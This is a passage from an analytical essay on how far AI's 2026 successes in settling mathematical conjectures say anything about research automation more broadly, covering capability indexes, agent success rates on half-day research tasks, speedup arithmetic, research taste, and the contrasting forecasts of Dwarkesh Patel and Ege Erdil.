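The October results are less clear evidence of new theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field. He was stunned to find it, and two papers that used it, in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. These solutions used a known technique in an unexpected place, as the unit-distance disproof did. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers,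 but he wrote this three days after the release, before anyone could have studied them all.

The line between old and new techniques may not be sharp. In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt described a continuum, since a new technique is arguably a hundred existing things put together. By that standard, AI has had new ideas, and the premise holds for at least some of the problems it has solved. But the stronger form of Epoch AI's July remark still stands, because none of these results clearly rests on a new theory that an AI system developed by itself.

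### Does the ability carry over?

The model that disproved the conjecture was a general-purpose one, according to OpenAI, with no special training for mathematics. This is some evidence that mathematical ability comes with wider reasoning ability. Epoch AI's capability indexes, which combine many benchmarks, show a looser connection:

| Model, September 2026 | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
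|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170, a record | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

The best model at mathematics was therefore not the best at software. Anthropic's models had been relatively stronger at software for several generations, which suggests that a company's training choices affect which field its models are better at. But the gaps were only a few points, and both models were strong in both fields.

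Even a perfect match between the two would provide little evidence about the premise, because software, like mathematics, is relatively easy to check. Checks turn occasional success into reliable success. A system that is right only 1% of the time will probably produce a right answer in 100 attempts, and in mathematics Lean can identify it. In a field without such a check, a researcher would have about 100 plausible answers and no quick way to find the right one. In laboratory science, each candidate might need its own experiment.

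Plausible text is easy to produce but takes work to check, as Litt found on arXiv. He counted 12 or 13 papers on the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, that appeared in one section of the site in September and October 2025. All but one were nonsense, and he believes language models wrote them. He could recognise a nonsense paper in seconds before such models existed, but these took him minutes because the introductions were reasonable and the mistakes were in the middle.

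OpenAI published more direct evidence about research work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the tasks that its researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of task, from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users to 79% for monitoring training runs.

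One company's models have settled conjectures that experts could not resolve for decades, yet its agents failed at more than half of these half-day tasks. The comparison is rough, because the agents may not have used the same model that solved the conjectures, and because it sets a few published successes against an average over all the tasks researchers handed over. But it shows that the hardest problem a model has solved is a poor guide to its everyday reliability.

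Reliability matters more as projects get longer. If a project consists of ten such tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, and any failure ruins the project, an agent will finish it about once in 2,400 attempts. At 90% per task, it would succeed about 35% of the time. Agents can notice some mistakes and try again, so the first estimate is too low. Still, the calculation shows why an agent can be useful to a researcher long before it can do the researcher's whole job.

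### Is problem-solving the bottleneck?

Suppose problem-solving takes up a share p of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part s times faster. The whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If p is a half and s is 10, the project goes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant solutions would no more than double its speed. If p is 90%, the same AI makes the project more than five times faster. Nobody has a good estimate of p, and it surely differs between fields.

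Researchers spend part of the remaining time choosing questions. Doing this well takes what mathematicians often call research taste, a sense of which questions are worth years of work and which approaches are promising. Tests on open problems cannot measure it, because the organisers supply the questions. OpenAI found its counterexample by running a model on a collection of Erdős problems, so Erdős had chosen the question decades earlier. OpenAI said in its announcement that people still choose the problems that matter.

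Taste is also hard to test. Mathematicians' tastes differ, even on Epoch AI's editorial board, so an examiner could not mark an AI system's choice of question as right or wrong. A fairer test would be whether other researchers take up the question, but finding out could take years.

A related skill is building theories, which supply definitions and general results that make many problems easier. Mathematicians may develop a theory for decades without aiming at any one problem. In May, Litt distinguished between working on problems and working on theory-building programmes, which are common in his field, algebraic geometry. He thought it unusual for a famous open problem to be solved by a short, clever argument instead of new theory. If he is right, most of the problems AI had solved by then came from a part of mathematics unusually favourable to it.

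Litt's views have changed a lot, though. In January he said the hardest open problems AI had solved were about as difficult as a low- or mid-tier problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He said that models had not really succeeded where creativity was needed, and doubted that their help with literature searches raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. Four months later he called the unit-distance disproof the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. He told Scientific American that the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something, but guessed that such cases would be "not that rare". AI had barely affected algebraic geometry, but he expected that to change.

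Litt argued in January that the main obstacle to high-quality AI mathematics, as in other fields, was that models could not do tasks that take a person months. He expected good mathematical research once models could handle software projects of that length. His argument fits poorly with what happened later, when a model disproved a major conjecture in response to one request. AI can evidently solve important problems without a long project, so solving them is weaker evidence that it can manage one.

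Gowers doubts that the other parts of research will stay human for long, and guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. Nicholas Williams, writing in Proofs and Prompts after the October release, thinks it is still part of a mathematician's work to decide what the good conjectures should be, but feels that the ability to solve problems no longer sets mathematicians apart. Neither offers evidence of how well current models do this other work, and solving existing conjectures can't show it.

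### Two forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has changed his forecast largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

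The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on November 27, he gave a median estimate of 2040 and about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

The 2030 and 2040 dates refer to different events. AI could match experts well before it took over all their work, so part of the ten-year gap may come from this difference. Erdil also doesn't rule out a very fast outcome. But the two forecasters clearly disagree about how quickly success in one field will spread to the rest.

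OpenAI's success rate on half-day tasks is one figure to watch. The odds of success nearly tripled between March and October, from about 0.3 to 0.85. If they rise by the same factor again by May 2027, the rate will be about 71%. A similar rise on tasks that take people weeks would support Patel's view, and so would independent laboratories confirming most of an AI system's predictions in a field where results are hard to check. A rate that stayed near 50% while AI kept settling conjectures would support Erdil's. These comparisons require tasks of similar difficulty, but researchers may give the agents harder ones as they improve.

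Evidence on taste and theory will come more slowly. Patel's view would gain support if mathematicians began to organise their work around definitions and conjectures that an AI system had proposed unprompted, or if AI companies made faster progress by letting agents choose which experiments to run. Erdil's view would gain support if agents wrote ever more code and proofs but AI research went no faster because people still had to decide what to try.

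Proving another famous conjecture would probably not settle the argument. Patel changed his mind a week before Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Erdil gave his median estimate of 2040 a week after the release.
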